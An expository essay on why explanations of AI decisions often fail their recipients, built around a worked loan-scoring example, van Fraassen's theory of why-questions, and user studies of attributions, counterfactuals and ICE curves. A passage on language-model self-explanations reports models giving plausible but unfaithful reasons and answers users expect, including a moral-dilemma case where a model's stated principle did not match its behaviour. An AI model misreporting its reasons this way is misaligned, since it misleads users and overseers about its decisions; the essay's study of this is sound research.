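# Why explanations of AI decisions fail to fit their users and contexts

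## What explainable AI is and what it promises

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that develops methods for making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, courts use them to estimate who will reoffend, and public agencies use them to look for fraud. Many of these systems return only a score or a label. XAI methods add an explanation of how the system reached that result. The explanation may be for the developer who built the system, a doctor or caseworker who works with it, the applicant whose case it decided, or a citizen who wants to know what an authority is doing.

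The hope behind explainable AI (XAI), which has changed little in fifty years, is that people will accept a machine's advice more readily, and use it better, if they can see the reasons for it. Governments now share that hope. De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022), in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, describe public bodies that look to XAI to answer criticism of opaque decisions, but argue that explanations will often fail to persuade the public.

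### Why people cannot read many models

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, is a black box because its owner does not publish it.

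Complexity is the harder obstacle, because disclosure does not remove it. People wrote the rules for older AI systems, but a machine learning model contains no list of rules. Developers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) note in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the internal state of such a model can include millions of interdependent variables. A bank's staff could see all of them and still not know why the model refused a particular customer.

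Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. The same model can be clear to its engineer but opaque to the patient whose treatment depends on it. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model whose computations its own developers cannot understand, one that a domain expert cannot connect to the science of the field, and one that a lay user cannot make sense of in everyday terms.

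### From rule traces to post-hoc explanations

The first explanations were easy to produce because the systems ran on rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, stored experts' medical knowledge as if-then rules. Under one rule, if an organism was gram-negative and spherical, it was *Neisseria* with a certainty of 0.8. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, the explanation feature began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in programming code. The team then saw that the same rule, in English, would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor.

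*Methods for Generating Explanations*, a paper by Scott, Clancey and colleagues that first appeared in 1977, includes a sample consultation in which a doctor questions a program's reasoning. The program prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program responds that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, then lists three facts it has already established and the rule it is trying to apply. Typing WHY again brings up the next higher goal, which is to identify the organism. The command HOW displays the evidence for an earlier conclusion. In one case that evidence is the doctor's own answer to a previous question, which the program cites with "You said so" and the question's number.

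Because MYCIN printed the rules it ran, its explanations were faithful, meaning that they accurately described what the system computed. They were less effective at helping people understand. MYCIN's developers found that the rules lacked the medical knowledge that would show why a conclusion followed from its premises, and that a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew.

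They were nonetheless convinced, with some reason, that explanation would bring acceptance. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that physicians ignored the advice of expert systems that gave no rationale. In a survey by the MYCIN group, 200 physicians ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for a computer consultant. The survey is evidence of what physicians wanted, but it cannot establish that explanations lead to better decisions.

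Machine learning removed the rules that a program could print, so researchers turned to post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after the fact for a model that people cannot read. Many of these procedures work with any model, because they only need to feed it inputs and record its outputs. The approach got its name, explainable AI, and much of its momentum from a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme's promises went well beyond MYCIN's. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides by the programme's manager (Gunning, 2017), lists the questions that users needed answered, including "Why not something else?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?"

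Researchers now openly disagree about whether explainable AI has delivered on its promises. Afroogh and nearly fifty co-authors want the field to stop trying to earn users' trust with post-hoc explanations of complex models. They cite a review of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021 in which most explanations were shallow. Few let users explore or question the system, although this feature helped understanding the most.

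### One loan decision, explained in several ways

The main types of explanation are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

Score = monthly income in hundreds of euros + 4 × years in the current job − 10 × payments missed in the past year

The bank approves anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant earns €3,000 a month, has been in her job for two years and has missed one payment. Her score is 30 + 8 − 10 = 28, so the bank refuses her.

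The formula is an interpretable model, meaning that its designers restricted its form so that people can read it directly. Rudin's examples include models with few inputs and models whose output can only rise as a given input rises. An interpretable model serves as its own explanation. Post-hoc methods exist largely because many researchers believe that interpretable models predict less well. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that on large modern datasets the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth, at least for data that come in meaningful columns. Her best-known example is a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes, and predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. She grants that deep learning brought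 major gains on images. Credit data come in meaningful columns, so a bank that says it needs a black box ought to show that the extra complexity improves its predictions.

A feature attribution gives each input a number showing how far it moved the output from a baseline, which is a reference case or comparison group. Here the baseline is the bank's average applicant, who earns €3,500, has four years in the job and 0.5 missed payments, and scores 46. For a formula of this kind, Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, multiplies each input's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

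| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight × gap | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (hundreds of euros) | 30 | 35 | 1 × (−5) | −5 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 4 | 4 × (−2) | −8 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −10 × 0.5 | −5 |
| Total | 28 | 46 | | −18 |

The attributions add up to the difference between the two scores: 46 − 5 − 8 − 5 = 28. Attributions are harder to calculate for more complex models, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and then averages those changes over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions meets three conditions: they sum to the output, an absent input's attribution is zero, and an input's attribution never falls when its contribution grows. The number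 of input combinations doubles with each added input, so software usually estimates the values.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have produced a different decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refused a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. The applicant above is 12 points short. Either an income of €4,200 a month or five years in her job would have been enough on its own. A clean payment record would have brought her only to 38 points, but combined with an income of €3,200 a month it would have been enough.

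Wachter and colleagues treat the smallest change as the ideal, but they concede that several different counterfactuals may be more useful, since some inputs are easier to change than others. They designed the method to help the person affected understand the decision, find grounds for contesting it, and learn what would bring a better result next time. The third aim concerns recourse, meaning actions that would turn a refusal into an approval. In the loan example in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), the bank offers recourse by showing the applicant a nearby data point that the model would approve, but she still has to work out what to do in real life to get there.

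An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots how the output for one person changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. For the applicant, the income curve is a straight line that reaches the threshold of 40 at €4,200, while the curve for missed payments peaks at 38. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these curves because averages can hide what a model does. In its simulation of 1,000 cases, one input raised the outcome for about half of the cases and lowered it for the rest. The average curve was nearly flat, as if the input did not matter, but the individual curves showed the two opposite slopes.

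Attributions, counterfactuals and ICE curves are also used on models that nobody can read. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) generated all three for individual credit applicants from a neural network with six inputs. The loan formula has an advantage as a test case because its explanations are exact and anyone can check them by hand. If a recipient still makes a mistake, approximation is not the cause.

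Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also write explanations of their own decisions. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, consider these self-explanations highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its recipient, whether or not it is faithful. A model could fluently attribute a refusal to unstable employment when the missed payment had made the difference. Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful. The model generates the explanation in the same way as the decision, without access to a record of how it decided. Asking for an explanation can itself change the decision. Models are also prone to invent things and to give users the answers they expect.

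Experiments give somewhat more support to self-explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. For example, one model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its verdict on a similar patient, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap between the predictors' unaided accuracy and perfect prediction. They also helped more than explanations written by other, stronger models, which is evidence against the view that models know nothing about their own workings. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the self-explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather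 than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

It is unclear whether larger models will fix this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models propose an edit to the input that would flip their own decision, and found that the edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues used a different test and saw improvement with size in two open model families, but no clear trend among commercial models.

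### Who receives explanations and what they want

No single type of explanation suits everyone. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) describe how recipients want different things over the life of a system. Developers want to find errors, choose inputs and repair training data, so a long table of attributions is useful to them. Managers want to know that the system is reliable and be able to justify its outputs to customers. Regulators and auditors want rigorous documentation that the system complies with the law.

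Professionals who use a system to help them make decisions, such as doctors, judges and caseworkers, have to combine its output with what they know about the case, so they need to know what the system leaves out. Rudin points out that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may be unaware of this.

The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, whether she can challenge the refusal, and what to do next. A citizen with no application pending may care more about the overall pattern, such as whether the formula turns away young people who have had little time to build up years in a job. An explanation of one refusal will not reveal that pattern.

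These wants conflict. The detail that satisfies an auditor can overwhelm an applicant, and Martens and colleagues observe that a counterfactual that helps the applicant may reveal a threshold the bank considers proprietary.

### Why the problem is socio-technical

De Bruijn and colleagues call XAI a socio-technical challenge, meaning that the result depends on people, organisations and rules as well as on the model. In the loan case, somebody at the bank chose the threshold of 40, a clerk recorded the missed payment, and internal and external rules determine whether anyone may overrule the score. A data entry error alone can decide a case, and an explanation can still describe faithfully how the model processed the wrong number. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype one COMPAS entry in a hundred, more than half of defendants' forms will contain at least one error.

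From three cases of government use, in Dutch fraud detection, British visa processing and American criminal justice, de Bruijn and colleagues derive seven challenges for XAI:

1. Lack of expertise: most people cannot follow the explanation or judge from it whether the decision was fair.
2. Contested explanations: the experts who translate a model for the public make choices that others can dispute.
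3. Changing data and decisions: models learn from new data, and explanations that once held stop being true.
4. Interfering algorithms: a decision often emerges from a chain of data sources and algorithms that influence one another.
5. Context-dependence: outcomes differ between individuals, so a general account of the algorithm may tell any one of them little.
6. Wicked problems: authorities apply algorithms to problems on which people disagree about both the facts and the values, and which have no single right answer.
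7. Explanations that may not match the procedure used: a sound causal story does not prove that the system followed it, and outsiders cannot check without an audit.

The list is based on illustrative cases, not tests with recipients, and its authors say that the challenges overlap. It is most useful for separating the challenges that better methods could fix from those they could not. Developers can reissue an explanation whenever the model changes, and an auditor can confirm that the bank runs the formula it published. Neither step would settle whether a year in the same job should count as much as €400 of monthly income.

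## An explanation as an answer to someone's question

A loan applicant who scores 28 when she needs 40 can receive several correct explanations of her refusal. Which one helps her depends on what she meant when she asked why. Philosophers of science have a theory about this, which provides the main argument that an accurate explanation can fail to help the person who receives it.

### What a why-question contains

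Philosophers once treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Carl Hempel's papers of the 1940s shaped the later debate. Hempel wanted a concept of explanation that, like mathematical proof, did not depend on the people involved. In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen added the context in which someone asks for an explanation. On his pragmatic theory, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the same words can express different questions in different contexts.

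Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, summarise his formal account. A why-question Q consists of three things, (P, X, R):

- **P, the topic**, is the fact that the asker wants explained.
- **X, the contrast class**, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The asker wants to know why P is true and the others are not.
- **R, the relevance relation**, is the kind of reason that the asker is looking for, such as a preceding event, a motive or a function.

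Van Fraassen illustrates contrast with the question of why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the asker means why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve, but a poor one if she means why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit. Van Fraassen illustrates relevance with an imagined father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb, when the father wanted an answer like "we are expecting company". The son's reply would have been right if the two had been rewiring the house.

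An answer has the form "P, rather than the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives it claims that P is true, that the other alternatives in X are false, that A is true, and that A is the kind of reason the asker wanted. Some why-questions have no answer of this form. Suppose a man develops paresis, a disease that strikes a minority of people with untreated syphilis. If his mother asks why he has it and his brothers do not, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if every member of his country club also had untreated syphilis, that answer does not explain why he fell ill and they did not. Nobody has a better one.

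Van Fraassen also proposed ways to rank answers, though he was less confident about this part of the theory. A good answer is likely to be true, favours the topic over the alternatives, and is not made irrelevant by a better answer. One of his examples is a university that admitted women at a lower rate than men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. If the history department rejects Janet, "because she is a woman" looks like an explanation, but her sex adds nothing once we know which department she applied to.

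### How people explain things to one another

While Van Fraassen argued from examples, Miller (2017) came to a similar view in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* by surveying more than 250 publications on how people explain things. He complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and drew several lessons for them from philosophy and psychology.

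Explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the alternative unspoken. They are also selected, because people don't expect a complete list of causes and pick out one or two, with some bias in how they choose. A cause usually satisfies people more than a statistic does. Explanations are also social, because the explainer fits them to what he thinks the other person already believes.

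Miller imagines a program that identifies spiders, insects and other arthropods from pictures. When a user asks why it labelled an image a spider rather than a beetle, it answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but one difference is enough to answer the question. The user then points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. In van Fraassen's terms, the user's contrast class includes octopus, a label the program could never have given.

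Contrastive questions can make the explainer's job easier. *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that answering such a question requires knowing only what differs between the two cases, not every cause of the event.

In an experiment that Miller describes, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people two colliding balls and asked what would have happened without the collision. Eye-tracking showed that participants traced the path the ball would have taken. This supports the idea that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, but it does not show that contrastive explanations of AI decisions work better than others. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the philosopher Ruben doubts that explanation is always contrastive, and thinks that traditional theories could accommodate contrast anyway. The case against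 standard XAI methods depends only on the weaker claim that people often have a contrast in mind.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, these ideas yield a short argument:

1. An explanation of a decision answers a why-question about it.
2. The asker's contrast and purpose determine which question that is.
3. An explanation method has a contrast and a kind of relevance built into it before anyone asks.
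4. Therefore the method's output can be true and still not answer the question that the person asked.

The opening premise is too strong if it covers everything people call an explanation. Miller himself allows for explanations that answer "what" and "how" questions, and a general account of how a system works may not answer any why-question. But someone whose application has just been rejected usually wants to know why, so the premise holds in the cases that matter here.

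Purpose matters as well as contrast. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that steers into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, the passenger needs to hear that the car was trying to save a life, and a court wants to establish who is responsible for the damage. An explanation that serves one of them is of no use to the others. Gilpin and colleagues therefore ask how someone will use an explanation, what its audience already knows, and what information the system has available to produce it.

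The premise about methods is easy to confirm from their definitions. SHAP, in its usual form, compares the applicant with an average and treats whatever moved the score as relevant. A counterfactual explanation compares refusal with approval and treats only changes to the inputs as relevant. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) finds similar commitments in methods for neural networks. One method defines an explanation as a sum of terms, one for each input, and another can explain an input only in relation to a reference point. The paper argues that such choices affect what an explanation means and where it is valid, even when they look like technical details.

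Explanations are often built to answer a developer's question. Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, write that many XAI systems offer insights that are useful for building models but are not what users understand by an explanation. They are consultants drawing on their own projects, so their claim rests on professional experience, not a controlled study.

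However, the methods are more flexible than the premise implies. A developer can replace SHAP's average with any case the asker has in mind, which changes the attributions, and an interactive system could let the asker choose the case herself. The premise describes how organisations tend to use the methods. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, found it remarkable that most proposed XAI systems ignored context and gave everyone the same generic explanation. The argument also shows only that an explanation *can* miss the question, and user studies are needed to find out how often this happens.

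### Three questions about one refusal

In the loan case, suppose the bank approved a colleague of the applicant who also earns €3,000 a month and has missed one payment, but who has been in his job for five years rather than her two. Suppose it also approved the applicant herself a year ago, when she earned €3,600 a month, had been in the job for one year and had missed no payments.

| Points from | Applicant now | Average applicant | Colleague | Applicant last year |
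|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 30 | 35 | 30 | 36 |
| Years in current job | 8 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −5 | −10 | 0 |
| Score | 28 | 46 | 40 | 40 |

**"Why was I refused rather than my colleague?"** She and her colleague differ only in their time in the job, which accounts for exactly the 12 points she lacked. The bank's standard attributions are correct, but they compare her with the average applicant. The points they assign to income and the missed payment cannot explain why the bank treated her differently from someone with the same income and payment record. She would also have got the loan on €4,200 a month, but that doesn't fit her question, because her colleague got it on €3,000. The counterfactual about five years in the job does fit, but she cannot tell without seeing her colleague's figures, which the bank is unlikely to show her.

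**"Why was I refused this year rather than last year?"** Her lower income took 6 points off her score and the missed payment took off 10, while the extra year in her job added 4. The standard explanation lists tenure as her greatest weakness, even though it is the only thing that has improved since last year. If her circumstances had stayed the same and the bank had raised its threshold, the reason would be the higher threshold, which is not in her data.

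**"Why does job tenure count at all?"** This question is about the formula rather than her refusal, and the contrast is a formula that ignores tenure. Attributions, counterfactuals and curves all take the formula as given. She can learn from them how much tenure counted and how much more she needed, but not why the bank counts it.

The question about tenure could also mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics, but ball bearings are round because someone designed them for a purpose. If the bank fitted its formula to past loans, the "how come" answer might be that customers with longer tenure had repaid more often. The "what for" answer might be that the bank wants to lend to people with steady incomes. Someone at the bank would have to supply either answer, because the formula contains neither.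 Or the applicant may mean that tenure should not count.

### Explaining is not justifying

Someone who asks why a decision was right is asking for a justification, whereas an explanation gives the reasons why the decision happened. A correct explanation may not justify the decision. Gilpin and colleagues describe an image model that diagnoses cancer and a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced the output. If the map highlighted the name of the hospital, it would correctly explain the diagnosis but also give a good reason to distrust it. Mattioli and colleagues add that a decision to use an AI system can be justified even if nobody can explain its outputs. Rozario and Čevora compare this to using a drug that has passed clinical trials when nobody knows how it works, and they use the comparison to argue for testing over explanation. Public authorities may owe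 people a justification as well as an explanation.

XAI researchers often blur the difference between an explanation and a justification. Mueller and colleagues note that some use "justification" for any explanation of a single decision. Gilpin and colleagues call "explanation" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings. They argue that researchers switch between its technical and everyday senses, and so produce explanations that satisfy some definition but don't do what users need.

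The bank describes its model when it publishes the formula. Van Fraassen held that explanations contain the same sort of information as descriptions, and that this information becomes an explanation when it answers someone's question. The formula would help explain to the applicant why she did worse than last year, but it is only a description to someone who asks why tenure counts, because it shows that tenure counts without giving the reason.

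Interpretability has no settled definition either. Miller uses it to mean how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and Gilpin and colleagues use it to mean how understandable an explanation's output is to its audience. Both senses differ from explanation, since an accountant may understand a model before anyone explains it and her client may still not understand it afterwards.

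### Whether the asker can make anything relevant

If the asker decides what is relevant, it seems that anything could explain anything. This was Kitcher and Salmon's central objection to van Fraassen's theory in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987). They argued that because he put no restriction on the relevance relation, for any two true statements there is a context in which one is the only explanation of the other. In their example, as Lloyd and Anderson recount it, the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class is every date in that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the stars and planets would then explain why he died on that day.

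Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that this misreads van Fraassen. He had written that a factor is relevant to an explanation only if accepted science treats it as relevant, and that context then selects among those factors. Since astrology is not accepted science, one should reject the question about Kennedy instead of answering it. Kitcher and Salmon thought that any such restriction would commit van Fraassen to saying that theories have an objective virtue beyond their fit with observable facts, which he denied.

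That dilemma matters much less for XAI than for van Fraassen's wider philosophy of science, because nobody in XAI needs to deny that there are facts about what a model computes. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused her because she applied on a Tuesday. This answer is wrong, even though she did apply on a Tuesday and may find it satisfying, because the formula does not use the date. Anyone can confirm this by running the formula.

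The limit has to depend on the model, not on what the people in the conversation believe. Lloyd and Anderson accept that someone with no scientific grounds for ruling out astral influence should not reject the question about Kennedy. Applied to AI, that concession would allow worse answers for people who know less. The recipient's satisfaction cannot be the test either. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer in which people were satisfied with empty reasons, as long as the reasons had the form of an explanation.

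Causal theorists such as Wesley Salmon and Peter Railton hold that what explains an event does not depend on who asks. Railton imagined an "ideal explanatory text" that sets out in full how an event came about. For Railton, a statement explains the event to the extent that it reduces someone's uncertainty about the text's contents. People want different parts of the text depending on their interests, but the text is the same for everyone.

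Van Fraassen borrowed a case that tests this view. After a fatal road accident, a doctor gives the cause of death as haemorrhage, a lawyer as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a faulty brake, and a town planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. A causal theorist would say that all four are giving parts of the same full account. Van Fraassen objected that the answers cannot simply be combined, because the planner takes the brakes as given and imagines the road without the shrubbery, while the carriage-builder takes the road as given and imagines better brakes. Lloyd and Anderson conclude that the two accounts describe the practice of explanation equally well but differ on what objectivity requires. The argument about XAI holds on either account. If Railton is right, the bank gave the applicant a true part of the full account of her refusal, but she had asked for a different part.

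### Why faithfulness is necessary but not enough

Researchers who share Rudin's preference for interpretable models would put faithfulness first, because even an answer to the right question is of little use if it misdescribes the model. They can also address the problem of contrast. If the applicant has the formula, she can compare her figures with last year's, or with her colleague's if he shares them, rather than depend on the contrast the bank chose.

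Gilpin and colleagues agree that an interpretable model is preferable, other things being equal, but point out that it is not always feasible, for example when a self-driving car contains a proprietary component or has to respond in real time. Their own scheme, though, gives faithfulness too little weight. They recommend high faithfulness in explanations for developers and regulators, but low faithfulness in explanations for the people affected by a decision, which are meant to build confidence. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know what the model really did at least as much as the developer does. Low faithfulness also risks leading people to trust a system that does not deserve it, a danger that Gilpin and colleagues themselves warn about.

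Even perfect faithfulness leaves a gap. Every explanation of the loan formula is exact, and none of them tells the applicant why tenure counts.

In the most defensible version of the theory, therefore, facts about the model and the bank that built it determine which answers are true, and the asker's question determines which of those true answers to give. This meets the objection that any answer could count as an explanation, and it keeps what the causal theorists and the advocates of faithfulness were right to insist on.

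Mattioli and colleagues observe that explanations are almost never unique, and in practice the organisation that issues them usually chooses which one to give, rather than the person asking. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant either that she would have had the loan with a clean payment record and another €200 a month, or that three more years in her job would have been enough. The first explanation directs her attention to her own conduct, while the second may lead her to ask why the bank counts time in a job.

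## When people misread a correct explanation

Suppose the bank gives the applicant a faithful explanation that answers her question. She may still draw a false conclusion from it. People usually have other questions too, such as what to do next or whether a friend would get the same result, and they look for the answers in the same explanation.

The scope of an explanation is the set of questions people can use it to answer correctly. The scope of a feature attribution, for example, does not include whether a different income would have helped the applicant. If she infers an answer from the attribution anyway, she can be right only by luck or because of something she already knew.

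### A correct number and the wrong remedy

Suppose the bank adds the term −(n − 3)² to its scoring formula, where n is the number of open accounts. If the baseline is a customer with three accounts, each person's attribution for accounts equals the value of this term.

| Open accounts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −9 |

A man with five accounts sees an attribution of −4 for his number of accounts. He takes the minus sign to mean that he has too few, opens a sixth and loses another five points. A woman with one account also sees −4, but she would gain three points by opening another. The same attribution can call for opposite remedies, so he could not have worked out the right one by reading it more carefully.

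The rule "it's negative, so increase it" fails even in the bank's original formula. The first applicant's missed payment had an attribution of −5, and missing another would have lowered her score by ten more points. Hardly anyone would conclude that she should miss more payments, because people already know that banks dislike missed payments. Readers supply the direction themselves and may not notice that it didn't come from the explanation. But a lender might plausibly want customers to have either more accounts or fewer, so common sense doesn't correct a wrong guess about accounts.

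Other explanations would have helped the man with five accounts. An ICE curve would have shown him a hump that peaks at three accounts. If he was three points short of approval, a counterfactual explanation would have shown him that four accounts were enough. But people can misread these explanations too. A customer with three accounts has the same steep-sided curve, although her accounts took nothing off her score. The first applicant's counterfactual about payments and income leaves out her time in the job, which had the largest attribution.

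### Model, explainer and recipient

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate these mistakes from other failures. In this account, an explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the method that generates the explanation is faithful and meets the user's needs, and the user understands the explanation and uses it properly.

The accounts example could go wrong at any of these points. If people with six accounts repay as reliably as people with three, the penalty is a mistake in the model, however well the bank explains it. If the software shows +4 when the model computed −4, the error is in the explainer. When the man with five accounts opens a sixth, he may have misread a correct explanation of a correct model.

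Bove and colleagues also describe explanations that contradict one another. Two methods can both be faithful and still disagree, because they define importance differently. A method that relies on random sampling can give different results each time it runs on the same case. Users may then reject the whole system, or choose the explanation from the more popular tool.

Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first, partly because developers can do so without involving users. But they also expect failures to overlap. For example, what people wrongly infer from an explanation depends partly on what its designers left out.

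### What nine people inferred

In a study published in September 2026, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people to observe them misreading correct explanations. All nine had applied for a credit card, and none had training in machine learning. The interviews lasted 70 to 90 minutes. Participants read about Alex, who had asked for a higher credit limit. A neural network had scored him at 31, and he needed 50.

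They looked at feature attributions, a counterfactual explanation and ICE curves for Alex, one at a time. They used each explanation alone to answer the same four questions, and described how they had reached their answers. No single explanation was enough to answer all four. The table shows which questions each explanation was enough to answer and, for the rest, how many of the nine people relied on an invented assumption.

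| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three inputs mattered most? | Within scope | 7 | 9 |
| Did this input's current value help or hurt? | Within scope | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | Within scope |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | Within scope | Within scope |

Participants generally answered well when the explanation contained the answer, but when it did not, they rarely concluded that the information was missing. Four people used the sign of an attribution to decide which way the input should move, as the man with five accounts did. Seven assumed that the inputs in the smallest counterfactual change had mattered most. All nine tried to judge importance from the ICE curves, and one reasoned that the on-time payment rate had "the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most".

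Everyone also assumed, reasonably, that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants. They would be right about the bank's formula, which adds four points to anyone's score for an extra year in the job. But in a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on the others, so another applicant's curve may have a different shape.

The researchers may themselves have read too much into ICE curves. They counted participants as correct when they added up improvements from several curves to reach 50. Each curve holds the other inputs fixed, so the sum can be wrong if the inputs interact. In their later experiment, the researchers asked only about changing a single input.

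Next, participants saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which contained the information they needed for every question. Most still relied on one favourite explanation and used the others to confirm what they already thought. One person had ranked the inputs by their ICE curves, thought the attributions matched, and took this as proof that curves show importance. Another could not understand the attributions and kept using the curves for everything.

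A chatbot did not reliably correct them either. It matched each question to a suitable explanation, but it never pointed out that the participant had misread the previous explanation. One participant read about attributions and still believed the inputs in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another saw a ranking of inputs for the model as a whole, noticed that it differed from the ranking for Alex, and was confused.

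Nine interviews can show how people reason when they make a mistake, but they are too few to show how common the mistake is. The study may also have encouraged guessing, since participants had to answer each question from a single explanation and may have felt they were expected to give an answer.

### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues call explanations of this kind leaky. They took the word from software development, where a leaky abstraction is a simplification that hides technical details its users sometimes need. An explanation is leaky when it hides something its recipient must know to interpret it correctly. The man with five accounts could see that −4 doesn't indicate which way to change that number only if he knew that the method compared five accounts with a baseline and did not test six.

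Whether a correct explanation misleads someone depends on what they want to learn from it. The attribution of −4 tells someone how many points his accounts took off his score, but it misleads him when he uses it to decide whether to open another. Every explanation answers a limited range of questions, and people misread it when they go beyond that range without noticing and fill the gap with an assumption.

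These misreadings are partly the fault of the explanation, not just of readers' biases. Bias may affect which assumption a person makes, but the explanation leaves out the detail that would show them the assumption is wrong. The participants' guesses were reasonable, and some would have been correct for a simpler model.

It also explains why the dashboard had so little effect. Someone who thinks he already has his answer from the curves has no reason to look elsewhere. If this is right, extra information will help much more when it comes with a statement of which conclusions the first explanation cannot support.

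### A system that states an explanation's scope

Xuan and colleagues drew on research into how people give up misconceptions to build such a system, called Explanation Navigator. A refutation text identifies a mistaken belief, explains why it is wrong and gives the correct alternative. It can change people's minds more effectively than the correct information alone.

The Navigator is a chatbot that works in four steps:

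1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that question.
3. If not, it tells the user why not.
4. It then displays another explanation that can answer it, and says why that one is suitable.

A language model interprets the questions and words the replies. Conventional software calculates the explanations, and the researchers wrote the descriptions of what each method can and cannot support. If the man with five accounts asked whether to open a sixth, the Navigator would reply that the attribution covers only his current number of accounts, and then show him the curve.

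The researchers tested the system online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either attributions or ICE curves, under one of three conditions. Some saw only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. Others used a restricted chatbot that stated the explanation's scope but offered no alternative. The rest used the full Navigator.

Everyone first studied two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. The researchers then took the chatbots away and asked ten questions about two new applicants. Four could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", an option on every question.

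| Correct answers (%) | Explanation only | Scope stated | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, outside scope | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| Attributions, within scope | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| Attributions, all questions | 49.3 | 61.5 | 76.0 |
| ICE curves, outside scope | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |
| ICE curves, all questions | 40.1 | 49.2 | 72.0 |

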